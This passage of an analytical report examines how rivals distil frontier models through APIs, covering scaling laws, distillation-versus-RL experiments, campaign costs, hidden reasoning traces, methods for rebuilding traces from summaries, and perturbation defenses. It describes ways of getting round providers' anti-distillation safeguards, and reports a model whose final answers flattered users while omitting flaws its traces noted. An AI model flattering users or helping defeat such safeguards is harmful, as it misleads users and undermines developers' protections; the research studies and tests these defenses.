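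AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 10,000 random guesses would produce about ten correct ones. A grader would have to check the working, or the test would have to use programming problems with thorough test suites. The s1 paper sampled the original Qwen 64 times per problem but scored only its most common answer, which never caught up with the distilled model. That scoring hides rare successes, so the result doesn't settle the question.

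A base model from 2025 may already have learned from reasoning traces on the web, so distillation may bring out an ability it already has instead of adding one. To avoid this problem, DeepSeek ran one RL experiment on a Qwen mathematics model from August 2024, a month before o1 appeared. After RL, the model scored 22.3 percent on AIME, against 7.9 percent for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version, so RL could bring out some of the ability without any traces to copy. A stronger test of whether a teacher's answers can add an ability could use an invented skill, such as a new programming language that only the teacher has learned.

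### Weak and strong base models

A distiller with a weak base model can't gain much from drawing out abilities the model already has, because it has few. If the teacher's traces convey a procedure, the distiller gains on problems where method matters more than knowledge, as DeepSeek's smallest student did on AIME. If they mainly convey the form of a solution, it gets benchmark scores that may drop on altered problems. Buying answers from the best available teacher may not help either. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* describes small models that did worse at mathematics after training on a stronger model's polished solutions than after training on their own, apparently because the stronger model's style was harder to learn. A distiller with a weak base model would usually do better to spend its money on pretraining.

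Under each of these explanations, a distiller with a strong base model is in a much better position. If distillation mostly draws out abilities the base model already has, a thousand traces from any decent reasoning model may be enough, and limits on how many answers a customer can collect would hardly slow the distiller down. If the form of the traces is what matters, the distiller doesn't need them from the best model and could use a cheaper one, such as GPT-4o, which cost a sixth as much per token as o1 when Lippmann and Yang wrote their paper. Hiding traces protects the teacher's developer only if a good procedure has to come from a good teacher. That may well be true of abilities beyond those tested in these experiments, which mostly covered competition mathematics, science questions and short programs.

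The companies now accused of distillation look more like the second kind. The student models that failed to match ChatGPT in 2023 had at most 13 billion weights, while Z.AI built GLM-5.4 on a model with 750 billion.

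## How much ability a given number of answers transfers

Even a distiller with a strong base model has to decide how many answers to collect. The milder version of the first premise is that one answer transfers little ability, so a distiller needs a great many. Researchers have tested parts of this claim, but rarely under the conditions a distiller faces.

### Scaling laws for distillation

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how well a model will do from its size and the amount of data it trains on. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, fitted one for students. They trained models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text, and measured each model's loss, its average penalty for predicting text it had not seen. In their formula, $L_T$ is the teacher's loss, $L_S$ the student's loss, $N_S$ the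 number of weights in the student and $D_S$ the number of tokens it trains on:

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde{L}_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here $\tilde{L}_S$ is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same amount of text, and the other letters are constants fitted to the runs. The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1 percent.

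The last factor shrinks as the student grows or trains on more tokens, but by less and less. Extra tokens can't make up for a student that is too small, because they don't change the term with $N_S$. A better teacher has a lower $L_T$, which helps the student directly but also enlarges the two middle factors, so the student copies its teacher less closely. Past a certain point the second effect is larger, and a better teacher produces a worse student. The researchers call this the capacity gap.

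The researchers also compared distillation with ordinary pretraining. Students trained on a modest number of tokens did better with a teacher, but with enough tokens ordinary pretraining always gave better results, and larger students needed more tokens to reach that point. When the cost of training the teacher was included, distilling a single student was never worthwhile. A company that distils through a competitor's API doesn't bear that cost, because the competitor has already paid to train the teacher.

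The law's conditions otherwise differ greatly from those of an API customer. The students in these experiments started from random weights and saw the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary, at every position in ordinary web text. An API customer gets one sampled token at each position, in text the teacher wrote, and usually trains a model that has already been pretrained. The law also predicts loss on web text, which doesn't directly measure whether a model can fix a bug. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise restricts the law to pretraining on existing text. With API data, additional tokens probably still bring diminishing returns and the student's capacity probably still sets a limit, but the formula is not a sound basis for estimating how many API exchanges a customer would need.

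Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, derive a rougher rule for students that train on sampled answers. They consider the gap between a student's loss on the answers it trained on and its loss on fresh answers of the same kind. If the student trains on $n$ independent answers, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the gap is at most

$$2\,\mathfrak{R}_n + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

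where $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\mathfrak{R}_n$ measures how easily a model of that type can fit random noise. For many types of model $\mathfrak{R}_n$ also shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the bound takes four times as many answers, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

By the same rule, the bound grows by a factor of about 3.2 when a distiller loses 90 percent of its answers, and tenfold when it loses 99 percent. So if Anthropic's defenses have cut the number of answers distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, as it estimates, the loss of learning is much smaller than those percentages suggest. A gap that was already negligible may still be negligible at ten times the size. Diao and colleagues add that a distiller seeking one skill needs far fewer queries than one copying a model's general behavior, since its questions don't have to cover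 every subject.

### Distillation, reinforcement learning, or both

In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) measured how one teacher answer to each of about 8,000 mathematics questions affects a small model. They trained one copy of each of eight Qwen, Llama and Gemma base models on the teacher's reasoning and answers, and another copy by reinforcement learning (RL) on the same questions without a teacher. For the models with up to 3 billion weights, they also trained a third copy by distillation and then RL. The teacher was a 14-billion-weight Qwen model already trained with RL, except for the smallest student, which had a smaller teacher.

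The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on three tests: GSM8K, which consists of school word problems, and the harder Minerva Math and MATH500.

| Base model | Before training | Distillation | RL | Distillation, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion weights | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
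| Qwen, 3 billion | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 70.0 | 80.1 | 82.2 | not run |
| Qwen Math, 7 billion | 65.2 | 84.7 | 79.3 | not run |
| Llama, 8 billion | 16.1 | 36.6 | 64.7 | not run |

RL beat distillation in every case except Qwen Math, which often wrote Python code and then made up its output. RL reinforced this behavior because the answers were often right, while distillation trained it away because the teacher's answers contained no such code.

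Distillation followed by RL scored best in all five cases the researchers could run, but its advantage over RL alone varied a lot. The Llama and Gemma students gained 6 or 7 points, while the three Qwen students gained between 0.5 and 1.3, which could easily be noise. Some of the Llama student's rise from its starting score of 2.2 may also come from learning the expected format, because the same untrained model scored 12.1 in another of the team's experiments.

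In DeepSeek's experiment with a 32-billion-weight Qwen, by contrast, training on R1's answers did far better than RL alone. The most likely reason is that R1 was far ahead of anything that Qwen model could reach by trial and error, whereas the teacher in the Oxford-led study was a somewhat larger Qwen trained in much the same way as the RL students. A rival that distils a frontier model is closer to DeepSeek's situation, so the table probably understates how much good answers help. The quality of the RL also matters. When Javaheri and colleagues ran their own three tests on published 32-billion-weight Qwen models, one distilled from R1 scored 91.4, between two RL-trained versions at 85.1 and 93.6.

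Having the teacher answer each question three or eight times instead of once slightly lowered the score of the smallest student. A stronger student apparently needs fewer examples. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen scored 79.6 after training on the thousand s1 questions, almost the 80.1 it scored after training on the full set, while the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen did no better on GSM8K after training on the s1 questions than before.

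Changing the teacher lowered the score more. With Qwen3, a newer 14-billion-weight model, as its teacher, the 7-billion-weight student fell to 54.4, well below its score before training. The cause may be the tests' limit of 2,048 tokens per answer rather than an extreme capacity gap. Qwen3 is a reasoning model that tends to write at length, and a student that had learned to do the same may have been cut off before finishing its answers.

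### What a student can sometimes solve

Accuracy after distillation turns out to be a poor guide to what the answers were worth. Javaheri and colleagues therefore also measured pass@k, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in $k$ tries. If a test has $M$ problems and the model solves problem $j$ with probability $p_j$ on each try, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left[1-(1-p_j)^k\right]$$

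Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. For large $k$, the measure approaches the share of problems the model can solve, however rarely. The team sampled 256 answers for each problem and calculated pass@k up to $k = 128$.

RL raised pass@1 more than distillation did, but distillation raised pass@k more at high $k$. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose that on a test of 100 problems, an RL-trained model solves 60 of them on 90 percent of tries and never solves the other 40. Its pass@1 is 54 percent and its pass@128 is about 60 percent. Suppose a distilled model solves 50 problems on 80 percent of tries, another 40 on 5 percent of tries, and the last 10 never. Its pass@1 is 42 percent, but its pass@128 is about 90 percent.

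The researchers give an explanation they call speculative, based on what the two methods penalize. On average, training on a teacher's answers minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\text{teacher}\,\|\,\text{student})$. If a teacher solves a problem half the time by algebra and half the time by geometry, and a student uses geometry once in a thousand tries, the divergence is about 2.8. It rises to 6.2 if the student uses geometry once in a million tries, and it grows without limit as that rate approaches zero. Distillation thus pushes a student to give some probability to everything its teacher does. Some of that probability ends up on wrong answers, which lowers accuracy.

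RL that rewards only correct answers, with a small bonus for variety, is equivalent to minimizing the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{perfect teacher})$, where the perfect teacher spreads its probability evenly over correct answers. For the student that ignores geometry, this divergence stays at or below 0.69 however rarely it uses geometry. RL therefore puts little pressure on a student to revive a neglected method as long as another one works.

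RL also can't reward a success that never happens. If a model has a 1 in 2,000 chance of solving a problem and makes eight attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.4 percent, so RL will nearly always learn nothing from that problem. If distillation raises the chance per attempt to 1 in 20, at least one of the eight succeeds about a third of the time. RL can then reinforce the success and make it reliable. Javaheri and colleagues describe DeepSeek as having trained R1 this way, through three rounds of distillation followed by RL.

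This means a student can benefit from its teacher's answers without matching the teacher. Right after distillation, the small Llama scored 19.8, below the copy that used no teacher, but after RL it reached 30.5, against 24.3 for the other copy. Testing it only before RL could therefore have made the answers seem to be of little use. The Llama's teacher was presumably still far ahead, since a smaller Qwen trained by RL scored 82.2.

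The result doesn't settle whether distillation adds new abilities or brings out ones the base model already had, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries would usually fail it in all 256 samples.

### How many exchanges are enough

All these students are small, and all the tests are in mathematics. For frontier models and long programming tasks, the main public statement comes from Anthropic, the company with the most to lose from distillation. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on operations it had disrupted, Anthropic says that distillation in its own research brought significant gains in coding, reasoning and agentic work (multi-step tasks in which a model uses tools on its own). It says these gains took fewer exchanges than the campaigns in the report had harvested.

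The report includes no data for this statement. It doesn't give the number of exchanges, name the student or describe the tests. The campaigns ranged from about 400,000 exchanges to more than 151 million, so the statement could be true whether 100,000 exchanges are enough or 100 million are needed. It is plausible, since the s1 student gained a lot from a thousand examples, but a developer can't use it to work out how far to cut a distiller's supply.

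Anthropic's August 2026 risk report counts a distillation attack as successful only if it yields roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and a real improvement on difficult tests of coding, hacking or biology, according to the security blog rud.is (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic checked for improvement by fine-tuning base models on transcripts of real use. The figure is part of a definition, so it doesn't prove that 10,000 transcripts are enough, but the company evidently worries about attacks of that size. Javaheri and colleagues point out that the test, like nearly all earlier research, stops after fine-tuning. A distiller that went on to reinforcement learning might get more from the same transcripts.

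By comparison, a 99 percent cut in harvested data would shrink the largest campaign from 151 million exchanges to about 1.5 million. A transcript of a long agentic session may include dozens of exchanges, but even at 50 each, 30,000 transcripts would remain. The same cut would leave the smallest campaign with 4,000 exchanges, perhaps too few to matter.

Counts of exchanges also overstate the number of training examples. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges in ten days to one laboratory, and says the laboratory used most of them to clean outputs it had already collected. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, suggests that most distillation is of this kind, with a company using many tokens to refine existing data into a few good tokens. The article predicts that gains will be uneven, and large mainly where a laboratory lacks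 its own complete training process for the ability.

Sources disagree somewhat about how far the gains spread. Anthropic says a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the exchanges used to train it contain little about either. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that gains grew with a stronger teacher and more data, but data from neighboring fields helped much less.

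### What the answers cost

Price is unlikely to limit a serious distiller. If we assume a campaign of 28.8 million exchanges, 3,000 output tokens per exchange, and a list price of $25 per million output tokens, the campaign would collect 86.4 billion tokens for $2.16 million. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following costs.

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| None | $2.2 million |
| 1,000 output tokens per exchange | $0.7 million |
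| 10,000 output tokens per exchange | $7.2 million |
| $75 per million output tokens | $6.5 million |
| Also paying for 20,000 input tokens per exchange, at $5 per million | $5.0 million |
| 151 million exchanges | $11.3 million |

In long sessions, an agent's input can cost more than its output, because the agent sends its whole working context to the model again at each step. The output bill passes $100 million only if the number of exchanges, their length and the price all rise together, to 151 million exchanges of 10,000 output tokens at $75 per million. The 10,000 transcripts in Anthropic's definition would cost $750 at 3,000 tokens each. List prices probably overstate what distillers pay, since Anthropic says they often use stolen cards and stolen API keys.

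Developers of closed models seldom publish what they spend on post-training, the fine-tuning and RL that follow pretraining, so that figure also has to be assumed. A $5 million API bill would be a twentieth of a frontier developer's post-training spending if that spending were $100 million, and half if it were $10 million.

Even the first comparison overstates the distiller's savings, because the answers replace only part of the work. Javaheri and colleagues call RL the most compute-intensive part of post-training, and a distiller that wants the best results has to run it as well. Suppose $60 million of the $100 million pays for RL and $40 million for writing tasks and example answers. A distiller that buys its examples for $5 million and runs all of the RL spends $65 million, a discount of 35 percent. The discount grows if a better starting point shortens the RL, but it reaches 95 percent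 only if the distiller skips RL and accepts a weaker model.

On these numbers, copying a model through API-only access still costs less than developing the original, though the saving may be much smaller than an estimate based on API fees alone. A developer can't fix this by raising its prices, because ordinary customers would leave before distillers did.

### What the answers leave out

A company without a strong base model can't get one at a reasonable price by training on answers from another company's model. In the experiments by Javaheri and colleagues, the smallest Qwen reached 41.6 percent after both distillation and RL, while the 7-billion-weight Qwen scored 70.0 percent before either. Even capable small models train on many trillions of tokens, according to Busbridge and colleagues, and the 86.4 billion in the cost example is less than 1 percent of ten trillion. Buying ten trillion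 tokens at the same assumed price would cost $250 million, not counting the computing needed to train on them.

Answers also don't supply computing power. Javaheri and colleagues had thousands of usable teacher answers but didn't have enough computing power to run RL on any model with more than 3 billion weights. They ran each RL job on four Nvidia A100 or H100 chips. A large laboratory has far more chips, but it also trains models hundreds of times bigger.

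An outsider also can't collect answers that a model never gives the public. Anthropic reports no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is generally available. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic had no plans to release an internal model it calls Model 2, which appeared to be stronger than Mythos.

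The protection can also cover a single ability. According to rud.is, Anthropic's Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 but comes with software that blocks more kinds of request. Anthropic says that a laboratory seeking hacking skills gave up on Fable 5 for this reason and turned to models with weaker safeguards.

Restricted access can fail without anyone stealing weights. In April 2026, contractors at data-labeling firms used a software flaw to get an API key that gave access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. A developer can also leak a private model's abilities by distilling it into a smaller model that it sells, since other companies may then be able to distil some of those abilities from the smaller model.

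## Hiding the reasoning trace

Developers can't price distillers out of an API, so they try to make each answer less useful as training data, mostly by keeping the reasoning trace on their own servers. The trace contains the intermediate steps that a student model can learn from, while many customers want only the result. The second premise, that developers can withhold the most useful material without hurting customers, is therefore most likely to hold for traces.

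### Why the traces disappeared

OpenAI hid the reasoning traces of o1, its first reasoning model, and explained why in its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). It wanted the option of monitoring the model's reasoning, and thought this would work only if the model could write freely. It therefore didn't train the traces to comply with its policies, and it didn't want users to read them in that form. It also cited "competitive advantage", which the software developer Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop other companies from training on the reasoning it had invested in.

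A provider could reasonably hide traces for monitoring or privacy reasons even if doing so did nothing to hinder distillation. Zhang and colleagues note that traces may contain a customer's confidential instructions or other private information, and Javaheri and colleagues mention reports that summaries keep memorized passwords and API keys from reaching users.

Google and Anthropic followed in 2025. Google's Gemini API at first returned full traces, and the s1 researchers got their thousand examples from it. Google then removed the traces from the API, and later from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. Anthropic has summarized its models' reasoning by default since Claude Opus 4 and, according to rud.is, counts this among its defenses against distillation. The Frontier Model Forum, which all three companies belong to, calls traces a prime target for distillers.

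Customers now usually get a summary of the model's reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that the summaries from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had a median length of about 592 tokens, roughly a quarter of the hidden reasoning. Customers still pay for the reasoning they don't see. When Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sent a question to Claude Sonnet 5.5 through a standard interface in *RECAST*, they were billed for 9,949 tokens and saw only the final answer.

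### What users lose

Developers who build on these models complained as soon as providers hid the traces. If a model that checks a company's invoices rejects a valid one, a full trace would probably show whether the model misread the date or applied the wrong rule. With only a summary such as "checking the invoice against company policy", the developer has to guess the cause, change the instructions and try again.

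Visible reasoning had been one of the main advantages of Gemini 2.5 Pro over OpenAI's o1 and o3, according to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user described reading the traces to catch and correct the model's misunderstandings. The user also found the traces more honest than the final answers, which tended to praise the user's work and omit flaws identified in the traces.

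Google conceded in *Massive Regression* that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed to debug their prompts and check Gemini's assumptions. In another reply, Google said raw traces could become a "critical requirement" as models do more of their work, including tool use, while reasoning.

The loss is smaller than it looks if the traces were never a reliable record. Wang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models' written reasoning left out things that had influenced the answer. But a summary of the trace has the same gaps and adds its own. The second premise is therefore already somewhat weakened, because withholding traces does hurt some paying customers. The companies evidently think the protection is worth it, but whether it is depends on how much protection they get.

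### How a summary gives the reasoning away

Suppose a user asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The model answers 40, and the summary mentions counting the multiples of each number, correcting for the overlap and subtracting. In the hidden trace, the model may have started by listing numbers one at a time and then abandoned that method. Outsiders can't tell, but anyone who knows some arithmetic can now write out a full solution. There are 50 multiples of 2 and 20 multiples of 5, and 10 numbers are multiples of both, so 60 numbers are divisible by 2 or 5 and 40 are left.

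The summary rules out most ways of attempting the problem, and the answer lets whoever reconstructs the trace check the result. A language model can also do this, even a fairly weak one, because filling in the steps of a solution is much easier than finding it. The trace only has to be good training material, not a copy of the teacher's. That seems easy to achieve, since the students in Lippmann and Yang's experiment learned nearly as much from traces GPT-4o had made up as from real ones.

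A closed model is valuable to a distiller on problems that have no published solution and that no open model can solve, because a correct answer and a few hints are hard to get any other way. For textbook problems, the answers are already public and the distiller can have an open model write out the reasoning.

In February 2026, Anthropic said that Moonshot AI had at one stage tried to "extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces".

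### Rebuilding traces from GPT-5.4 mini

Zhang and colleagues ran the most detailed public test. They trained a helper model on the questions, answers and visible traces of an open reasoning model, teaching it to write reasoning that might connect a question to its answer. The helper then wrote traces for 10,000 questions that GPT-5.4 mini had answered, using GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries. They fine-tuned two small students, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen and an 8-billion-parameter Llama, on these traces.

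The table gives the students' scores in percent. MATH500 contains 500 competition problems, and JEEBench has harder questions in physics, chemistry and mathematics. The helper's training data here came from an open model, DeepSeek's R1.

| What the student trained on | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the untuned student) | 71.2 | 42.1 | 28.3 | 16.6 |
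| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 13.0 | 27.6 | 6.3 |
| Its summaries and answers | 19.8 | 16.4 | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| Rebuilt traces and its answers | 76.0 | 52.4 | 43.7 | 19.9 |
| R1's own traces and answers | 72.2 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 23.8 |

One of the paper's headline results is that Llama scored 52.4 on MATH500 after training on rebuilt traces, against 16.4 after training directly on summaries and answers. The 36-point gap overstates what Llama learned, because the untuned model already scored 42.1. Rebuilt traces raised its score by about 10 points, and training on summaries and answers lowered it by about 26. A student that trains on outlines presumably learns to write an outline and then guess. So hiding traces works very well against a distiller who simply trains on whatever the API returns.

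The last row counts more against the claim that the rebuilt traces steal something. Anyone could train on traces from R1, which is free to download, and this did about as well as or better than the rebuilt traces in three of the four columns. Using GPT-5.4 mini added little because R1 is roughly as good on these tests (91.6 percent against GPT-5.4 mini's 91.4 on MATH500). Zhang and colleagues expect rebuilding to help when the closed model is much stronger than any open model the distiller has, which is also the case that worries frontier developers.

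They approximated that case in a second experiment by treating R1 as the closed model. The helper learned from a distilled version of R1 with only 1.5 billion weights, which scored 32.6 on JEEBench, compared with 87.1 for the full R1. Because R1's real traces are public, they could also measure how much a student lost by training without them.

| What the student trained on | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, JEEBench |
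|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.3 | 16.6 |
| The small open model's traces | 19.7 | 11.3 |
| Traces rebuilt from R1's answers alone | 29.7 | 16.3 |
| Traces rebuilt from R1's summaries and answers | 36.3 | 24.2 |
| R1's real traces | 43.7 | 23.8 |

With summaries, Llama gained as much as it did from the real traces, and Qwen gained about half as much as it did from the real ones. The rebuilt traces differed considerably from the real ones, averaging about 5,000 tokens against 6,100 and scoring 53 out of 100 on a measure of shared words.

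Without summaries, neither student improved by more than a point or two, which could be chance. This suggests that providers could strengthen their defense by no longer returning summaries, since much of what leaks may be in them when the closed model is far ahead of anything the distiller owns. The evidence is thin, though. With the better helper, which had learned from R1, dropping GPT-5.4 mini's summaries lowered Qwen's JEEBench score by only 2 points, and a distiller in late 2026 has much better open models to learn from than either of these.

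Other results in the paper are less favorable to the distiller. When the researchers used the weak helper against GPT-5.4 mini itself, Qwen reached 31.6 on JEEBench and Llama 16.8, hardly better than with no training. This may be because OpenAI's summaries reveal less than the ones the researchers wrote for R1. Rebuilt traces also did not help with programming. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen stayed at 28.9 and Llama fell from 13.1 to 10.0. But R1's real traces also lowered Llama's score, so these results probably reflect the student models and the training data's focus on math more than the hidden reasoning.

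Qwen scored 80.8 on MATH500 after training on traces for 15,000 questions, but 67.0 with 5,000, which is worse than with no training. Collecting 10,000 answers and summaries cost $173.28, so hiding the trace adds little to the cost of distillation.

### After reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues tested their student models right after fine-tuning. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation followed by RL beat either alone, and asked whether RL would also close the gap between rebuilt and real traces. They rebuilt the traces more simply, by having a small model with no special training write out the reasoning from the summaries and answers.

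The first experiment used an open teacher, a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, so that rebuilt traces could be compared directly with the original ones. The student was a Llama model with 3 billion weights. Right after distillation, the student trained on rebuilt traces did worse than the one trained on original traces. After RL on the same questions, the two performed essentially the same, and both did clearly better than a student trained only with RL. RL seems to need only occasional successes to build on, and both kinds of trace apparently provided them.

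Javaheri and colleagues then repeated the test with three commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For Claude and GPT-5 mini, students trained on rebuilt traces again did about as well after RL as students trained on the full hidden ones. This comparison was possible because researchers have found ways to recover full traces from closed models. Providers have been blocking these methods, and Wang and colleagues recovered no traces from Claude Sonnet 5.5 when they tried three published ones. Google had already blocked them for Gemini, so there is no full-trace result for that model, but Javaheri and colleagues infer from the other two that rebuilding would work there too. They told all three companies about the results before publishing, and the companies agreed to publication.

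Here too the students had at most 3 billion weights and every test was in mathematics. If students trained on rebuilt traces match those trained on full ones, the rebuilt traces may be as good, or the students may be too small to learn whatever else the full traces contain. A student with hundreds of billions of weights might show a gap that a 3-billion-weight Llama can't. The main comparisons also leave out the GSM8K word problems, where students sometimes forgot more after training on rebuilt traces.

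Javaheri and colleagues also avoided the companies' strongest models, partly for safety reasons. They argue that summaries reveal the substance of the reasoning regardless of model size, but they acknowledge that nobody has shown whether the same kind of information matters for a large student. It may not. A summary of a competition solution can name the one trick that solves the problem, but a summary of six hours of debugging would have to leave out most of the dead ends, and an agent may learn the most from those.

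The result weakens the second premise in the tested cases. Any serious distiller can use RL, so a provider that publishes only summaries of the reasoning trace gets much less protection than a test right after fine-tuning would suggest.

### Anthropic's test of its own defenses

The distillation section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is the closest a provider has come to publicly testing its own defenses. The company lists distillation among the ways its releases speed up AI development elsewhere, along with rivals' use of Claude for their own engineering, the spread of its research and the investment its success attracts. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's definition of a distillation attack, which covers only extraction that gets around controls such as regional restrictions and breaks the usage policy.

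Summarizing the traces still left some reasoning in the visible output. When Claude works as an agent, it writes short passages, which rud.is calls connector text, between tool uses. For example, an agent fixing a bug might write that the test fails because the loader returns text where the program expects a date, and that it will look at the loader next. Anthropic now passes every such passage of 50 to 500 tokens through a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which replaces it with a shorter paraphrase.

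When Anthropic ran its fine-tuning test with the defenses on, the student models' gains fell clearly in agentic coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. The public accounts don't give the size of the drop. The test is better evidence than the academic experiments in one respect, because it covers a current model and the long tasks that distillers want.

The defenses had other problems. For a few days after the launch of Claude Fable 5, a bug weakened the paraphrasing on one service that offered the model. rud.is reports that in mid-July the defenses covered only Fable 5. This presumably refers to the paraphrasing, since the summaries go back to Opus 4. Anthropic describes the defenses as "not yet highly robust" against someone trying to get around them.

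The test also did not include RL, which erased the deficit in the experiments by Javaheri and colleagues. RL might not do so for a large model on coding tasks, but Anthropic has the compute to find out. Until someone does, the drop that Anthropic measured shows that the defenses set a distiller back, but not how much of that setback would remain after the rest of the training.

This defense also has a downside for users. A developer watching an agent work now sees a paraphrase of its comments as well as a summary of its reasoning. thezvi considers this a real loss but thinks it is necessary to prevent distillation.

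### Working that users ask for

Hiding the trace doesn't hide reasoning that belongs in the answer. A student who asks for help with a proof wants every step, and a programmer who asks why a function is slow wants the explanation. The Frontier Model Forum reports that distillers ask for the same kinds of answers, such as step-by-step solutions to hard problems, critiques of another model's reasoning, or full explanations of a grade, including the criteria and how the model found the errors. The Forum adds that each of these requests also has innocent uses, which makes distillers hard to identify.

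In 2024, OpenAI built this overlap into o1. It acknowledged that hiding the model's traces had disadvantages and said it tried to compensate by teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer. Repeating those ideas makes the answer more useful to customers, but also to a student model trained on it.

Wang and colleagues went furthest, rebuilding reasoning from final answers alone for Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3. They report a check on only one competition problem and trained no student models. Their work shows, as expected, that a model can write plausible reasoning from an answer, but not whether a student model would learn anything from that reasoning.

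Providers could go further and shorten the answers themselves. Javaheri and colleagues think competition rules this out. They give the example of a mathematician who asks for a proof. Leaving out steps would make more work for a distiller, but also for the mathematician, who could switch to a rival's model that shows the steps.

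## Altering answers so that they train rivals badly

A provider that would lose customers by shortening its answers can instead change how the model writes them, hoping that the text stays as useful to people while a student model learns little from it. Researchers call this output perturbation. The second premise depends heavily on it, because a provider can hide a reasoning trace but still has to send the customer an answer.

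### Favoring tokens that harm a student

The best-known method, *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025), acts when the model picks its next token. The developer doesn't know which model a distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy student, as a stand-in. It also chooses a task that students should fail to learn, such as school mathematics. For each candidate token, the method estimates whether one small training step on that token would raise or lower the proxy's loss on the task. The developer's model then becomes more likely to write the tokens that raise the loss.

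Doing this directly would mean working out a separate training step for each of 100,000 or so tokens, at every position in the answer. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. They copy the proxy, move the copy's weights $\theta_P$ slightly in the direction that increases $\ell$ fastest, and compare the probabilities that the two versions give to each token $x$:

$$\hat{\Delta}(x) = \frac{\log p(x;\,\theta_P + \epsilon\nabla\ell(\theta_P)) - \log p(x;\,\theta_P)}{\epsilon}$$

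Here $\epsilon$ is a very small number, and $\hat{\Delta}$ is positive for tokens that the damaged copy rates as more probable than the sound one does. The teacher, with weights $\theta_T$ and temperature $\tau$, then draws its next token from

$$x_{t+1} \sim \frac{1}{Z}\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\log p(\cdot \mid x_{1:t};\,\theta_T) + \lambda\,\hat{\Delta}(\cdot)\right)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defense. At zero the teacher writes normally. If $\lambda\hat{\Delta}$ is higher by 1 for "therefore" than for "so", the odds of "therefore" against "so" grow by a factor of about 2.7.

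Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 as the teacher, a Qwen model as the proxy and a Llama model as the student, so the defense had to work on a student from a different model family than the proxy. At one setting, the teacher still solved 70 percent of its test problems, while the student did worse than it would have without training on the answers. Raising the sampling temperature alone did the same harm only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20 percent. On the school word problems in GSM8K, Libon and colleagues reported roughly a 40 percent loss of accuracy for the student and a 20 percent loss for the teacher.

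Few customers would accept the loss in answer quality. Javaheri and colleagues think that even a 10 percent cut in the teacher's performance would probably rule out deployment. In a published example with the teacher at 82 percent accuracy, its reasoning about a girl saving for a wallet reads almost normally, apart from a stray adjective and an arithmetic slip that it corrects. At 71 percent, its answer to a question about a painter's sales includes several lines repeating the word "fiber" and a refusal to discuss painting, then gives the correct total.

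### Retraining the teacher or rewriting its reasoning

Antidistillation sampling needs two extra runs of the proxy for every token the teacher writes. *DOGe* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by building the defense into the teacher's weights. It fine-tunes only the final layer, which scores each token, in 100 training steps. One part of the loss keeps the teacher's answers correct. The other pushes its probabilities away from those of a proxy student, and applies only to the reasoning so that the final answers stay the same.

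The teacher gained about one point in mathematics and lost 2.4 points on one commonsense test. Two students with a billion weights each scored 9 to 39 points below their baselines on four tests, including tests of subjects not used in the defensive training. The paper describes the baseline student in one place as distilled from the original teacher and in another as not distilled, so the size of the effect is hard to interpret. The method is also sensitive to its strength setting. A third of the chosen strength gave modest protection, and at about three times the chosen strength, teacher and student both scored close to zero. When Ngo and Chattopadhyay reproduced the method, the teacher sometimes wrote nonsense tokens or switched languages.

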